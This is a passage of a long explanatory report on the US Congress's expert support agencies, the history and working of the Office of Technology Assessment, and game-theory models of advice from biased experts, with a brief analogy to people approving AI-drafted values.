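# Legislatures' own expert staff, the abolition of the US Office of Technology Assessment, and what people would need to check values drafted by an AI

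## Why would a body that votes on other people's drafts need its own experts?

Legislative support agencies are non-partisan expert bodies that work for a legislature rather than the executive. They research questions for members, estimate what bills would cost, audit what departments have spent and, in some countries, study the likely effects of new technologies. The United States Congress has three large ones: the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). It had a fourth, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), until 1995, when Congress cut off the office's funding.

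Legislatures need their own experts because they vote on a great deal that they did not write. Departments draft bills, budgets and weapons programmes, and the officials who drafted them then explain them to a committee. In this report, the drafter is whoever prepares the text, plan or figures, and the ratifier is whoever must approve or reject them. The drafter has often spent years on the subject, while the ratifier may have only an afternoon and yet has to answer to voters for the decision. This division of labour is a problem because the ratifier learns about the draft mostly from the drafter rather than from somebody neutral.

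Honesty on the drafter's side helps less than one might expect, because a committee that cannot check testimony cannot tell a candid witness from a self-serving one. Even candid officials may overrate a programme they have spent a decade on. The committee needs rival experts who both know enough to test the drafter's claims and do not depend on the drafter.

### The complaint, 1963 to 1972

American legislators described this problem in the early 1960s, when research was taking a growing share of the federal budget and President Kennedy had promised, in May 1961, to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, by the historian Kunkle (1995), traces the argument from George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, to the founding of OTA. In January 1963 Miller said that his committee worried about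 hasty decisions coming down to it and had no good way to evaluate them. "We have to take a great deal on faith," he said. He added that members were not scientists, but they were not "the rubber stamps of the administrative branch" either. A Republican colleague, James Fulton, said that the committee relied on the Bureau of the Budget, itself part of the executive, and that nobody there weighed one scientific programme against another.

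Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska made the fullest case that August, when he introduced a bill for a congressional office of science and technology. He said the president could call on the whole scientific community, while Congress had "no source of independent scientific wisdom and advice". Committees too often took advice, he added, from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved the funding.

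Bartlett's complaint combines two problems that can occur separately. People who conceived a plan know it well but are badly placed to see its flaws, and people who will spend the money may see the flaws but have a reason to keep quiet. The problems are separate because a contractor hoping for work has a financial stake without being attached to the plan, while a retired designer is attached to it without the financial stake. Calling more witnesses therefore helps a committee only if some of them have neither problem.

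His bill never reached the floor. In December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, he told a House subcommittee that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that by law belonged to Congress. He wanted elected officials, not scientists, to decide how much to spend on which research, and to understand the costs and implications of that choice when they made it.

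Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, told a new House subcommittee on science, research and development that the government had "exceeded the congressional ability to deal with what the executive is doing". His testimony is better evidence than legislators' own requests for more staff, because he worked for the executive, which was the drafter. The subcommittee's chairman, Emilio Daddario of Connecticut, had already noticed that borrowing experts would not be simple. The National Academy of Sciences, the obvious source, had worked closely with the executive from its beginnings but had no such relationship with Congress.

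A 1964 staff study nonetheless recommended that Congress rely on existing institutions, making better use of the academies and adding technically trained people to its committees and to the Legislative Reference Service, as CRS was then called. Six years later, James Symington of Missouri told the same subcommittee that Congress had tended "simply to accede to administration initiatives", some of them hastily or inaccurately promoted.

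The bill to create OTA came to the House floor in February 1972. Charles Mosher of Ohio, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, told the chamber that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The opponents whom Kunkle quotes objected more to creating a new office than to Mosher's claim that Congress lacked expertise. H. R. Gross of Iowa saw "one more boondoggling board" and asked why GAO could not hire the few people required. John Rousselot of California wondered whether more committee staff would be enough. Mosher had argued earlier in the debate against giving the work to an existing agency. GAO examined programmes after the fact, he said, and the research service had neither the right kind of competence nor the right interests for it.

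Jack Brooks of Texas had a different worry, that the bill would give the president control of the new office by letting him appoint some members of its board. The House accepted Brooks's amendment, which filled the board with members of Congress, and passed the bill by 256 to 118. Kunkle infers from the episode that the bill would have failed if its sponsors had not presented the office as help for Congress against the executive.

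These speeches strongly suggest that members of both parties felt dependent on the people they were supposed to check, but they are no evidence that better advice would have changed any particular vote.

### The four agencies

The **Congressional Research Service** is the oldest. Congress founded it in 1914 within the Library of Congress. It answers questions from members and committees and writes background reports on almost any subject before them. Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings, reports that it has about 596 staff and produces some 75,000 tailored responses to congressional offices a year, though no firmer total was available. Legis1, a news site on Congress, reports that the service employs roughly 400 policy analysts and attorneys. Its statute guarantees it "complete research independence", in the words of Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration,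 quoted in the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

**The Government Accountability Office**, which Congress set up in 1921 as the General Accounting Office, is the auditor. Its staff examine how departments spend money and whether programmes work, and they recommend changes. Its acting head, Brown (2026), reports in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 percent of its resources. It is by far the largest of the four, with funding for the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff in fiscal year 2026, and it has requested funding for 3,210 in fiscal year 2027.

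An act of Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, and the office began work in earnest in early 1974. A technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely good and bad effects and the policy options it leaves open. The Congressional Research Service counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications that OTA produced in just over two decades. For most of its last decade, the law capped its staff at 143 employees, and contractors did much of the remaining work. OTA no longer has any staff, although Congress never repealed the act that created it.

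**The Congressional Budget Office** dates from 1974. Its analysts project what the government will spend and collect if the laws stay as they are (the baseline), then estimate how much a proposal would change those figures (the score). CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Mission* (2026) rules out policy recommendations. The office had 274 positions in March 2026. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, its director, Swagel, said he expected to shrink it to about 268 because cybersecurity and payroll costs had risen faster than its budget.

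The three surviving agencies together employ a little over 4,000 people. Derek Kilmer, who chaired the hearing published as the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Modernizing the Congressional Support Agencies* (2022), said that Congress's capacity for information and analysis needed to be "on par" with the executive's. If he meant size, the budget has never come close. The whole legislative branch, including police and buildings, has received about 0.4 percent of discretionary budget authority (the spending power Congress grants each year) since at least 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). Nearly all the rest goes to the executive. A legislature's analytic capacity (the staff, skill, time and access to data it has for examining a proposal itself) will always be small compared with the drafter's. Its analysts can't redo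 the drafter's work, but they can hope to test some of the claims that matter most.

### How much of this was Nixon?

Congress created two of the four agencies within two years and enlarged the other two around the same time. Peter Blair, who wrote a book on OTA, reports that many people saw this expansion as Congress reasserting its authority in response to Richard Nixon's presidency. Kunkle groups OTA with the War Powers Act of 1973, which limits a president's freedom to send troops into combat without Congress.

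President Nixon had refused to spend money that Congress had voted, a practice called impoundment, which Congress restricted in the same act that created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In January 1973 he abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. He was angry that science advisers had opposed two of his programmes before Congress: a missile defence system and the Supersonic Transport, a government-backed airliner that would fly faster than sound. This showed legislators the weakness of relying on the president's experts to check his proposals, since he could dismiss them. When Senator Edward Kennedy defended the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1974, in the middle of the Watergate scandal, he said that "recent events" had shown the need to strengthen Congress.

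The quarrel with Nixon explains fairly well why Congress built so much so quickly, but not why members wanted their own experts to begin with. Miller and Bartlett, both Democrats, complained about the executive in January and August 1963, when a Democrat led it. The House passed the OTA bill four months before the Watergate break-in, and Nixon signed it three months before he disbanded his science advisers. Republicans split 76 to 79, so the vote did not simply pit one party against a president of the other. The better explanation is the one members gave ten years earlier, that they could not evaluate what the executive sent them. A ratifier in that position depends as much on a friendly drafter as on a hostile one, though a hostile drafter makes it easier to find the votes for a remedy.

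### Facts, judgment and alternatives

The "expertise" Miller and Mosher were missing could mean three different things. A ratifier can lack facts, judgment or alternatives, and supplying one may do nothing for the others. With the Supersonic Transport, for example, a member of Congress might not have known how loud the aircraft would be over a town. The member might have had the noise figures and the passenger forecasts but lacked the judgment to tell whether the forecasts followed from the surveys behind them. Or the member might have found the whole case sound but never heard that the same money could buy something better, because nobody had proposed an alternative.

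Even skilled legislative staff can lack data that the executive holds. For many years the Department of Education gave CBO data on the incomes of students who received federal grants and loans. In the summer of 2024 the department began taking some of this information directly from the tax authorities. That made it federal tax information, which CBO has no legal authority to see for this purpose. Swagel told Congress that the change would significantly diminish his office's ability to analyse the student aid programmes from the spring of 2026. Only a change in the law would restore CBO's access.

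Judgment is the ability to tell a strong argument from a weak one in a field the drafter knows well. Mosher described its absence in a 1966 interview, saying that most committees deal with subjects "on which the whole human race has had some experience", but his did not. The exception among his colleagues was Weston Vivian of Michigan, who had a doctorate and an engineering background. Mosher called his questioning of expert witnesses "a revelation". All the members heard the same testimony, but Vivian could tell which parts to question.

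Alternatives are the easiest of the three to overlook, because a ratifier reading an accurate, well-argued draft may not notice that anything is missing. Whoever writes the proposal has agenda power, the advantage of facing a side that can only say yes or no. A legislature limited to those answers compares the draft with doing nothing, and may approve a mediocre plan because it is better than nothing. Senator Hubert Humphrey had this in mind when he said at one of the OTA board's first meetings that the office should let Congress give the executive's programmes "some healthy competition of ideas".

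Mosher made nearly the same division in his 1972 speech, when he said he wanted Congress "to ask sharper questions, demand more precise answers, to pose better alternatives". Facts, judgment and alternatives also call for different kinds of help. A right of access to the drafter's data will often supply facts, if someone enforces it. Judgment needs trained people whom the ratifier has reason to trust. Alternatives usually cost the most, because someone has to do the same kind of design work as the drafter, with less money and time. CBO's scores chiefly help members judge a proposal's figures, whereas the 1972 act expressly required OTA to identify alternative methods and programmes.

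Under some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence, an AI system would work out principles or priorities for an AI's conduct, and people would then approve or reject the draft. Much like Miller's committee in 1963, those people would be answerable for a decision on a subject that the drafter knew better and had itself explained to them. They too could lack facts, judgment or alternatives. Bartlett, however, could assume that the country had plenty of capable scientists who had no part in the programme under review, and that Congress had only to hire some. If the drafter were an AI system that reasoned better than any available person, it is much less obvious whom the people voting on its draft could hire.

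## What can a second expert do for the one who decides, in theory?

Senator Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice from the people who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Economists and political scientists have since built mathematical models of that situation. The models leave out most of what happens in a real legislature, but they let researchers calculate how much a biased expert's advice is worth and see where better information stops helping.

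### What a biased expert's advice is worth

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert knows a fact that matters for a decision and sends a message about it to the person who decides. The expert loses nothing by sending the message, and the decider cannot check it, so game theorists call it cheap talk. The two would make slightly different decisions even if both knew the fact.

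Suppose the right budget for a programme is equally likely to be any figure from zero to $1 billion. The department (the drafter) knows the right figure, but the committee (the ratifier) does not. The committee's loss grows with the square of its error, so missing by $200 million is four times as bad as missing by $100 million. The department always wants $100 million more than the right figure, and the committee knows this. If $1 billion is scaled to 1, the department's bias is 0.1.

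If the committee believed whatever it heard, the department would add $100 million to every figure. Once the committee learned to subtract $100 million, the department would add $200 million, and so on until exact figures meant nothing. The department can still convey a rough range. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the expert reveals only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, but the theorem stands.

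The ranges must be set so that the department has no reason to lie about which one contains the right budget. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that each boundary must equal twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1 and outer boundaries at 0 and 1, in billions of dollars, the only inner boundary is 0.3, since 1 = 2 × 0.3 − 0 + 0.4. The department says only whether the right budget is below or above $300 million, and the committee picks the middle of that range, which is $150 million or $650 million. A department that knows the right figure is exactly $300 million would like $400 million, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Three ranges won't work, because the rule would put the first inner boundary below zero.

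With this advice, the committee's expected squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and settled on $500 million. More than a third of the original uncertainty remains, even though the department knows the answer exactly. This is the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the department says anything it likes and the committee ignores it.

### When an in-house analyst does better

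An unbiased analyst on the committee's staff could know much less than the department and still be more useful. If the committee adopts the analyst's estimate, its expected squared error is the square of the analyst's standard error (the typical size of an error). The analyst's estimate is therefore more useful than the department's advice if its standard error is below about 0.176, or $176 million.

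The committee has another option, though, which is to let the department set the budget. It would then overspend by $100 million every time, for a squared error of only 0.01. Rubber-stamping is better here than listening to the department sceptically, because a department that decides for itself uses everything it knows, and one that only advises cannot get most of it across. To beat a rubber stamp, the analyst's standard error must be below $100 million, the size of the bias itself. Wolitzky's rule gives the figures for other biases:

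| Department's bias | What it can credibly report | Squared error on its advice | Squared error if it decides | Standard error the analyst must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Below $133 million, $133–467 million, or above | 0.016 | 0.0025 | $50 million |
| $100 million | Below or above $300 million | 0.031 | 0.010 | $100 million |
| $200 million | Below or above $100 million | 0.061 | 0.040 | $200 million |
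| $300 million | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 | $289 million |

A legislature that wants nearly what the department wants therefore needs a very good analyst to do better than saying yes, while even a fairly mediocre analyst can help if the department is strongly biased.

These comparisons treat the analyst as a replacement for the department's advice. A real committee would hear both, and the department might say less once it knew an analyst was there. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, better outside information or an additional adviser can leave the decision-maker worse off for this reason.

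The model's pessimistic result about the department's own advice also depends on details. If only four budgets were possible, $250 million apart, a department with a bias of $100 million would tell the truth, because moving up a whole step would overshoot what it wanted. A department that only wants something approved may also be candid about which of two projects is better. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds by truthfully naming the better one. He doubts the seller would stay honest if they cared even slightly which one sold.

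Crawford and Sobel also assume that nobody can verify what the expert says. An analyst who can verify it helps the committee more than one who offers a competing estimate, because the committee can then demand proof from the expert and treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence is unfavorable.

### A second expert who also has a stake

Often the only other person who knows the subject has an interest in it too. In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. Both know the truth exactly, and everyone knows which way each of them leans. If they lean the same way, the decision-maker always does as well by hearing only the less biased one. Consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions. A debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

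For example, an air force general and an aircraft manufacturer both want a large aircraft order, so neither has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. A budget official who wants a small order does. But the official's bias also has to be moderate. In an earlier version of the paper, Krishna and Morgan (1999) added that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". If each side would make the same claim whatever the facts were, a committee learns nothing about the facts from hearing both.

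A second expert with the same bias as the first can still be useful, because real experts make honest mistakes and someone with different blind spots can catch some of them. Krishna and Morgan's model leaves out this benefit because its experts never make such mistakes. The benefit also disappears if both experts make the same errors, which is a particular worry with AI models.

The conclusion also changes if the decision-maker can commit in advance to how it will use the advice. Under that assumption, *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reports nearly the reverse, that a second expert can help even if they are at least as biased as the first, and that two experts with equal biases are better than two with opposite biases.

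Wolitzky describes another way to get the truth from two biased experts. The decision-maker questions both and, if they disagree, makes a decision that both of them hate. Each then tells the truth because each expects the other to. He calls the assumption behind this example illustrative rather than realistic, and the method would work badly with fallible experts, who would often disagree in good faith and be punished for it. Still, a committee choosing its witnesses should consider their biases, whether they hear each other's answers before giving their own, and what happens if they disagree.

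### Getting someone to find out

So far we have assumed that the experts already have their knowledge. In practice, somebody has to work for months to acquire it, and needs a reason to do so.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued for hiring two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. In their model, the decision-maker can move in either of two directions or leave things as they are. There may be evidence for either move, and evidence for both cancels out. Investigators can't forge evidence, and their pay can depend only on the decision.

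Suppose that searching one side of the question takes 1 unit of effort and turns up evidence 30 percent of the time. A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the decision moves has a 30 percent chance of earning it by searching one side. Searching both sides raises the chance only to 42 percent, because evidence on both sides leaves the decision unmoved. The bonus must be worth about 8.3 units to make the second search worthwhile, so the expected payment is 3.5 for 2 units of work. If two advocates each search one side and earn a bonus only when their own side prevails, each has a 21 percent chance. Each then needs a bonus of about 4.8, and the expected payment to both together is 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would get a single investigator to search both sides.

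*Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to pay that depends on the information provided and again finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents. This is a real but limited argument against relying on neutral support agencies. CBO analysts earn the same salary whichever way a vote goes, and professional pride may lead them to search both sides. Advocacy also requires an advocate on each side, and if only the department has done any research, a hearing has just one effective advocate even when opposing witnesses testify.

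Better analysis can also make the drafter work less. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which projects are good. A superior who finds out chooses the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, for fear of picking something worse, so he has real authority although she keeps formal authority. Lack of time has the same effect. They mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives.

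Hiring analysts gives a legislature back some real authority, but a department that expects Congress to overrule it has less reason to develop good proposals. Suppose the department's favourite project is worth 70 percent as much to the committee as the committee's own favourite. Suppose also that the department's chance of being well informed is 100 percent when the committee's is zero, and falls by one point for every point the committee's rises. A committee that is never well informed then gets 70 percent of the best possible result, while one that is well informed 20 or 40 percent of the time gets about 65 percent. The committee does better than it would without analysts only if it is well informed more than 57 percent of the time, even before counting their pay.

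I have assumed

 a steep response, and most departments would probably react less sharply. The example does show how a small amount of analytic capacity could be worse than none.

This danger applies to initiative, not to honesty. Aghion and Tirole point out that where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, closer checking makes people behave better. Auditors looking for misspent money are therefore less likely to discourage a department than analysts who second-guess its designs. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's is better off keeping information from her, because she would use it to overrule him. Departments may share less with a legislature that gets better at overruling them, which makes a legal right to their data more valuable.

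Legislatures face a similar trade-off with their own committees. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why a chamber often gives up its right to amend a committee's bill. In their model, a committee can study a policy's consequences, which takes effort, and it wants a slightly different policy from the one the chamber wants. If members can amend freely, they will use what the committee has learned to move the bill back to their own position, so the committee gains little from studying. If they can only accept the bill or keep the status quo, the committee gets more of what it wants and has a reason to study.

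The chamber gets expertise from a committee by making concessions to it on policy. This is worthwhile if members dislike uncertainty and the committee's aims are close enough to theirs. A support agency lets the chamber pay salaries for expertise instead.

### What information cannot win

A ratifier loses a lot from a take-it-or-leave-it vote when the drafter wants something very different. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much. Their example is a school superintendent who puts a budget to local voters and wants it as large as possible, perhaps because he believes in education. He knows what the voters want, they know what he is proposing, and there is only one vote. If they reject the budget, spending goes to a level fixed by law.

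On a scale where 0 is the ratifier's ideal budget, negative numbers are smaller budgets and positive numbers are larger ones. If the status quo is at −0.4, the ratifier will accept any budget from −0.4 to +0.4, because none of these is further from its ideal than the status quo. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) The drafter proposes +0.4 and gets it through agenda power alone, without any deception. The ratifier knows everything and is still no better off than if nobody had proposed anything.

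Now suppose the draft is really at 0.6, but the drafter describes it as 0.3. A ratifier without analysts approves it and ends up worse off than under the status quo. If analysts reveal the true figure, the ratifier can vote no. The drafter then proposes 0.4, and the ratifier accepts. Analysis helps by reducing the ratifier's distance from its ideal from 0.6 to 0.4, but even perfect analysis of the draft can't reduce it further.

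A second expert can achieve more by analysing the status quo. Suppose doing nothing would leave the budget at −0.1, but the drafter has persuaded everyone that it would leave it at −0.4. If the expert corrects the error, the ratifier will refuse anything above +0.1. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of voters who will agree to spend more on a new bridge the worse the old one is. They also warned that a proposal then before Congress, to review programmes from a budget of zero every five years, could strengthen the agencies it aimed to restrain, because members who could not let a programme disappear would have to accept a large budget for it.

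*Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) changed the model so that voters knew the status quo but could not see exactly what the draft contained. The drafter then proposes its own favourite policy, because the contents cannot affect the vote. A trustworthy endorsement, such as word from a friendly organisation that the draft would increase spending, helps voters choose between the draft and the status quo, but it does not make the drafter write a better draft. In the budget example, that endorsement would not even help with the choice, since drafts at 0.2 and 0.6 would both increase spending.

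Lupia also reports laboratory elections based on the model. With no information about the proposal, participants cast the vote they would have cast under full information 67 percent of the time. This rose to 73 percent when they could see that the proposer had paid to hold the election, and to 95 percent when they knew everything. The option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 55 percent of elections with no information, 86 percent when participants could see that the proposer had paid, and 92.5 percent with full information. Seeing that the proposer had paid thus produced much of the improvement in outcomes that full information did, but only in choosing between the two options on offer.

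The ratifier can get closer than 0.4 to its ideal only if it can change the options. If it can amend the draft, it can move it to 0. If it can't, but someone else can put a rival plan to a vote, a plan at 0.2 forces the drafter to come within 0.2 as well. Analysts can help design such a plan, and OTA routinely listed options in its reports, but a listed option doesn't constrain the drafter unless somebody has the right to propose it.

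Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Real drafters do not know exactly what a legislature will accept, and most have to deal with it again next year. But relaxing the assumptions does not always help the ratifier. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the drafter makes a series of proposals, each voted on against the winner of the last vote. Even though the voters are sophisticated and the drafter cannot make binding promises about later proposals, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. The result covers policies with several dimensions and disputes over dividing money, where she can keep finding a new majority for the next step. A single ratifier with steady preferences would be safer, since it could refuse any path that left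 it worse off.

A right to amend weakens this kind of control, but it brings back Gilligan and Krehbiel's problem, which is that people have less reason to study a subject if they expect others to rewrite their bill. Salaried analysts ease that problem because they are paid the same whichever version passes. They give a legislature some chance of amending a bill without losing the expertise it needs to do so well.

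## How did the Office of Technology Assessment work, and which drafts did it test?

A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA, with three members of each party from each chamber. The House had first voted for a ten-member board with six seats for the majority party but, as Kunkle recounts, negotiators for the two chambers settled on an even split. Neither party could outvote the other, whichever controlled Congress. The board appointed a director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner. He sat on the board but could not vote.

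Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start an assessment. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. Ordinary members who wanted an assessment had to persuade one of these three to request it.

OTA also had a legal right to the drafter's data. According to the Congressional Research Service, executive departments had to supply the information, statistics and technical help it requested, and a majority of its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. The board apparently never used its subpoena power, according to *Science and Congress*, a history of the office in The New Atlantis. OTA could not run laboratories, so its staff mostly collected and judged other people's research.

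Congress added a twelve-member advisory council to bring in outside expertise. Ten members came from the public, and the heads of the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service held the other two seats. The council could review OTA's work only when the board asked it to, so it otherwise had little influence over the board.

OTA began with $2 million and a staff of 42 in fiscal year 1974. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, although in real terms it had peaked three years earlier. The cap on permanent staff was first set at 130 for fiscal year 1978 and reached 143 for fiscal year 1985. The reported number of staff jumped to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, but the Congressional Research Service suspects this was because OTA had started counting contractors.

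### From request to report

The most detailed description of OTA's method comes from a critic. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Warner (1984) counted 15 stages in an assessment. In the first, OTA's staff talked regularly with committee staff, suggested studies they might want, and waited for the committee's formal request. A Senate aide described this to Warner as continual "lobbying".

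A screening committee inside OTA then considered how Congress would use the study, what staff and contracts it would need, and who had a stake in the answer. If the proposal passed, it went to the board, which met for less than an hour on average and usually approved proposals by acclamation. OTA staff had normally settled any disagreements with the members' aides beforehand.

A small team ran each project, typically a director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. They recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The panel for a 1993 study of drug companies' research spending included economists, activists, company officials, liberals and conservatives. Panels usually met three times to criticise the work, but the staff wrote the report.

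This division of labour meant that the panel did not have to agree. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in 2006 that the National Academies, by contrast, generally ask a diverse group of experts for a consensus recommendation. A group that must reach consensus may leave out the points its members cannot settle, which are often the ones a legislator most needs to hear about.

Contractors in universities and industry did large parts of the research, especially in the early years. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then read a draft, including the government agencies whose programmes it discussed. An agency could object to a draft but not block it, because the project team decided which criticisms to accept. The team had to account for its choices in a memo to the director, and then the board, listing the main criticisms and OTA's responses. A full report ran to 200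 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000.

The finished report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each. Leary (1995), in the New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that OTA was not allowed to recommend a single policy. The Congressional Research Service lists no such ban in its summary of the 1972 act, so OTA may have held back more because of its position. Its director answered to six Republicans and six Democrats, and almost any recommendation would have made him enemies. One leading congressman complained that he needed "clear strategic advice" and was getting a list.

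Warner thought OTA's quality controls were, on the whole, about as careful as those of the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Budget Office. This is useful evidence because he spent most of his paper attacking the office. His main complaint was about publications that had not gone through all these stages.

### Who controlled the staff?

OTA did not work this smoothly at first. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted OTA's first study to settle an argument about generic drugs, on which drug manufacturers and administration experts had given his health subcommittee contradictory testimony. This was a good use for a second expert, but the board approved the study without waiting for the views of the advisory council, which was not due to meet for another month. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975, which Kunkle attributes to the board's sidelining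 of the council.

Board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In 1976 a House commission said the office was falling "substantially short" of expectations, and the dispute became public the next year. Emilio Daddario, OTA's first director, who had championed the office as a congressman, resigned in May 1977. A week later Marjorie Holt, a Republican board member, quit, complaining that Kennedy dominated the office. The press reported that Kennedy had forced Daddario out to make room for a former aide. Both men denied it, but conservatives who already distrusted OTA now had a reason to discount anything it published.

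The even split between the parties had not prevented this, because equal seats stop one party from outvoting the other but do little to limit the influence of a chairman who takes more interest than his colleagues and has friends on the staff.

John Gibbons, the physicist who became director in 1979, often gets the credit for repairing the damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) says OTA recovered because the board stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels, and because Gibbons kept the office out of partisan fights. The New Atlantis gives much of the credit to his predecessor, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware with a doctorate in chemistry. The heads of the national academies had warned Peterson not to take the job unless he could hire and fire staff, and he ended the board's patronage soon after he arrived.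 He later recalled that when one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, he replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation.

Peterson also wanted more say over what OTA studied. He consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of priorities, which included population growth and mentioned contraception. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a board member, objected strongly, and Peterson left in early 1979 after less than a year and a half. Kunkle says Congress came close to eliminating the office during Peterson's tenure.

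Gibbons kept OTA's independent staff but gave up its independent agenda, surveying committees every year about what they needed and letting them choose the subjects. From then until OTA closed, members of Congress decided which questions to ask, and the staff chose the experts and wrote the answers. Elected members have a strong claim to decide what they need to know, but a much weaker claim to decide what the analysts will find.

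### A shield against missiles

The executive put this arrangement under the most pressure over missile defence. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for research into a system that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles before they reached American soil, and admitted that this might take until the end of the century or longer. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) says the department asked more than 50 scientists and engineers both to assess whether the goal was feasible and to design a research programme to reach it. Congress was again hearing about a plan from the department that would spend the money, the same situation Senator Bartlett had complained about in 1963.

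OTA expected Congress to ask about missile defense in space, so it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former OTA employee who became secretary of defense three decades later. He had a high security clearance and spent three days at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. Carter wrote in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) that he had full access to classified studies but could give an adequate picture without them, because the underlying physics was well known. Since much of the information was already public, Congress mainly lacked someone who could judge it.

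The new weapons would attack missiles during the boost phase, the few minutes in which their rockets burn. This phase is attractive to the defender because a large missile is hot, easy to see and fairly fragile, and may still hold ten warheads that later separate and travel among decoys. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for about five. But one of the better objections to the Defense Department's plan came from studies done for the department itself. They had shown that a missile about the size of the MX, with a 25 percent smaller payload, could finish burning in under a minute, at an altitude of only 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere would protect it from some of the proposed beams.

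Carter also explained why protecting cities is much harder than protecting missiles in their silos. Suppose ten Soviet warheads threaten ten silos, and the United States needs only one silo to survive. If the Soviet Union aims one warhead at each silo, the United States can pick a silo at the last moment and protect it with a single interceptor. Now suppose the warheads threaten ten cities, and the United States wants to save them all. The Soviet Union can aim every warhead at the same city, so each city needs ten interceptors, or 100 altogether. If the Soviet Union then adds ten warheads, the silos require one more interceptor and the cities require 100 more.

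The example assumes that interceptors never miss and can defend only the place where they stand. It does not apply to orbiting weapons that attack missiles just after launch. For those, Carter argued instead that experts had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed weapon. Most of the countermeasures were possible with existing technology and looked fairly cheap, whereas nobody had built the weapons or knew what they would cost.

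Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had compared people who doubted a missile shield to the experts who said the atomic bomb would never work. Carter answered that the bomb's builders had to overcome only the constraints of nature, which stay the same while engineers work around them. He argued that the designers of a missile shield would face an opponent who studied their design and changed his own in response.

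He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was so unlikely that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". He was more cautious in judging limited defences, such as one that protected missile silos. Whether they were worthwhile depended on strategic aims, which informed people disagreed about, and the administration had not said which aim it was pursuing. He pointed out that without a stated aim, Congress had no standard for judging the programme's progress.

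### "Numerous errors" and "false conclusions"

OTA published Carter's work as a background paper, a category that did not need the board's approval. The paper had no advisory panel and cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Two members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas, had asked for it before a hearing on April 25, 1984. OTA sent it to the board only two days earlier, and Pressler released it the next day. At the hearing, Gibbons read out long passages and appeared to agree with them.

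Many readers took the paper for OTA's official verdict, an easy mistake to make after the director quoted it to a Senate committee. Its main conclusion also went further than OTA usually did, because telling Congress that a goal should not be the basis of national policy is very close to making a recommendation.

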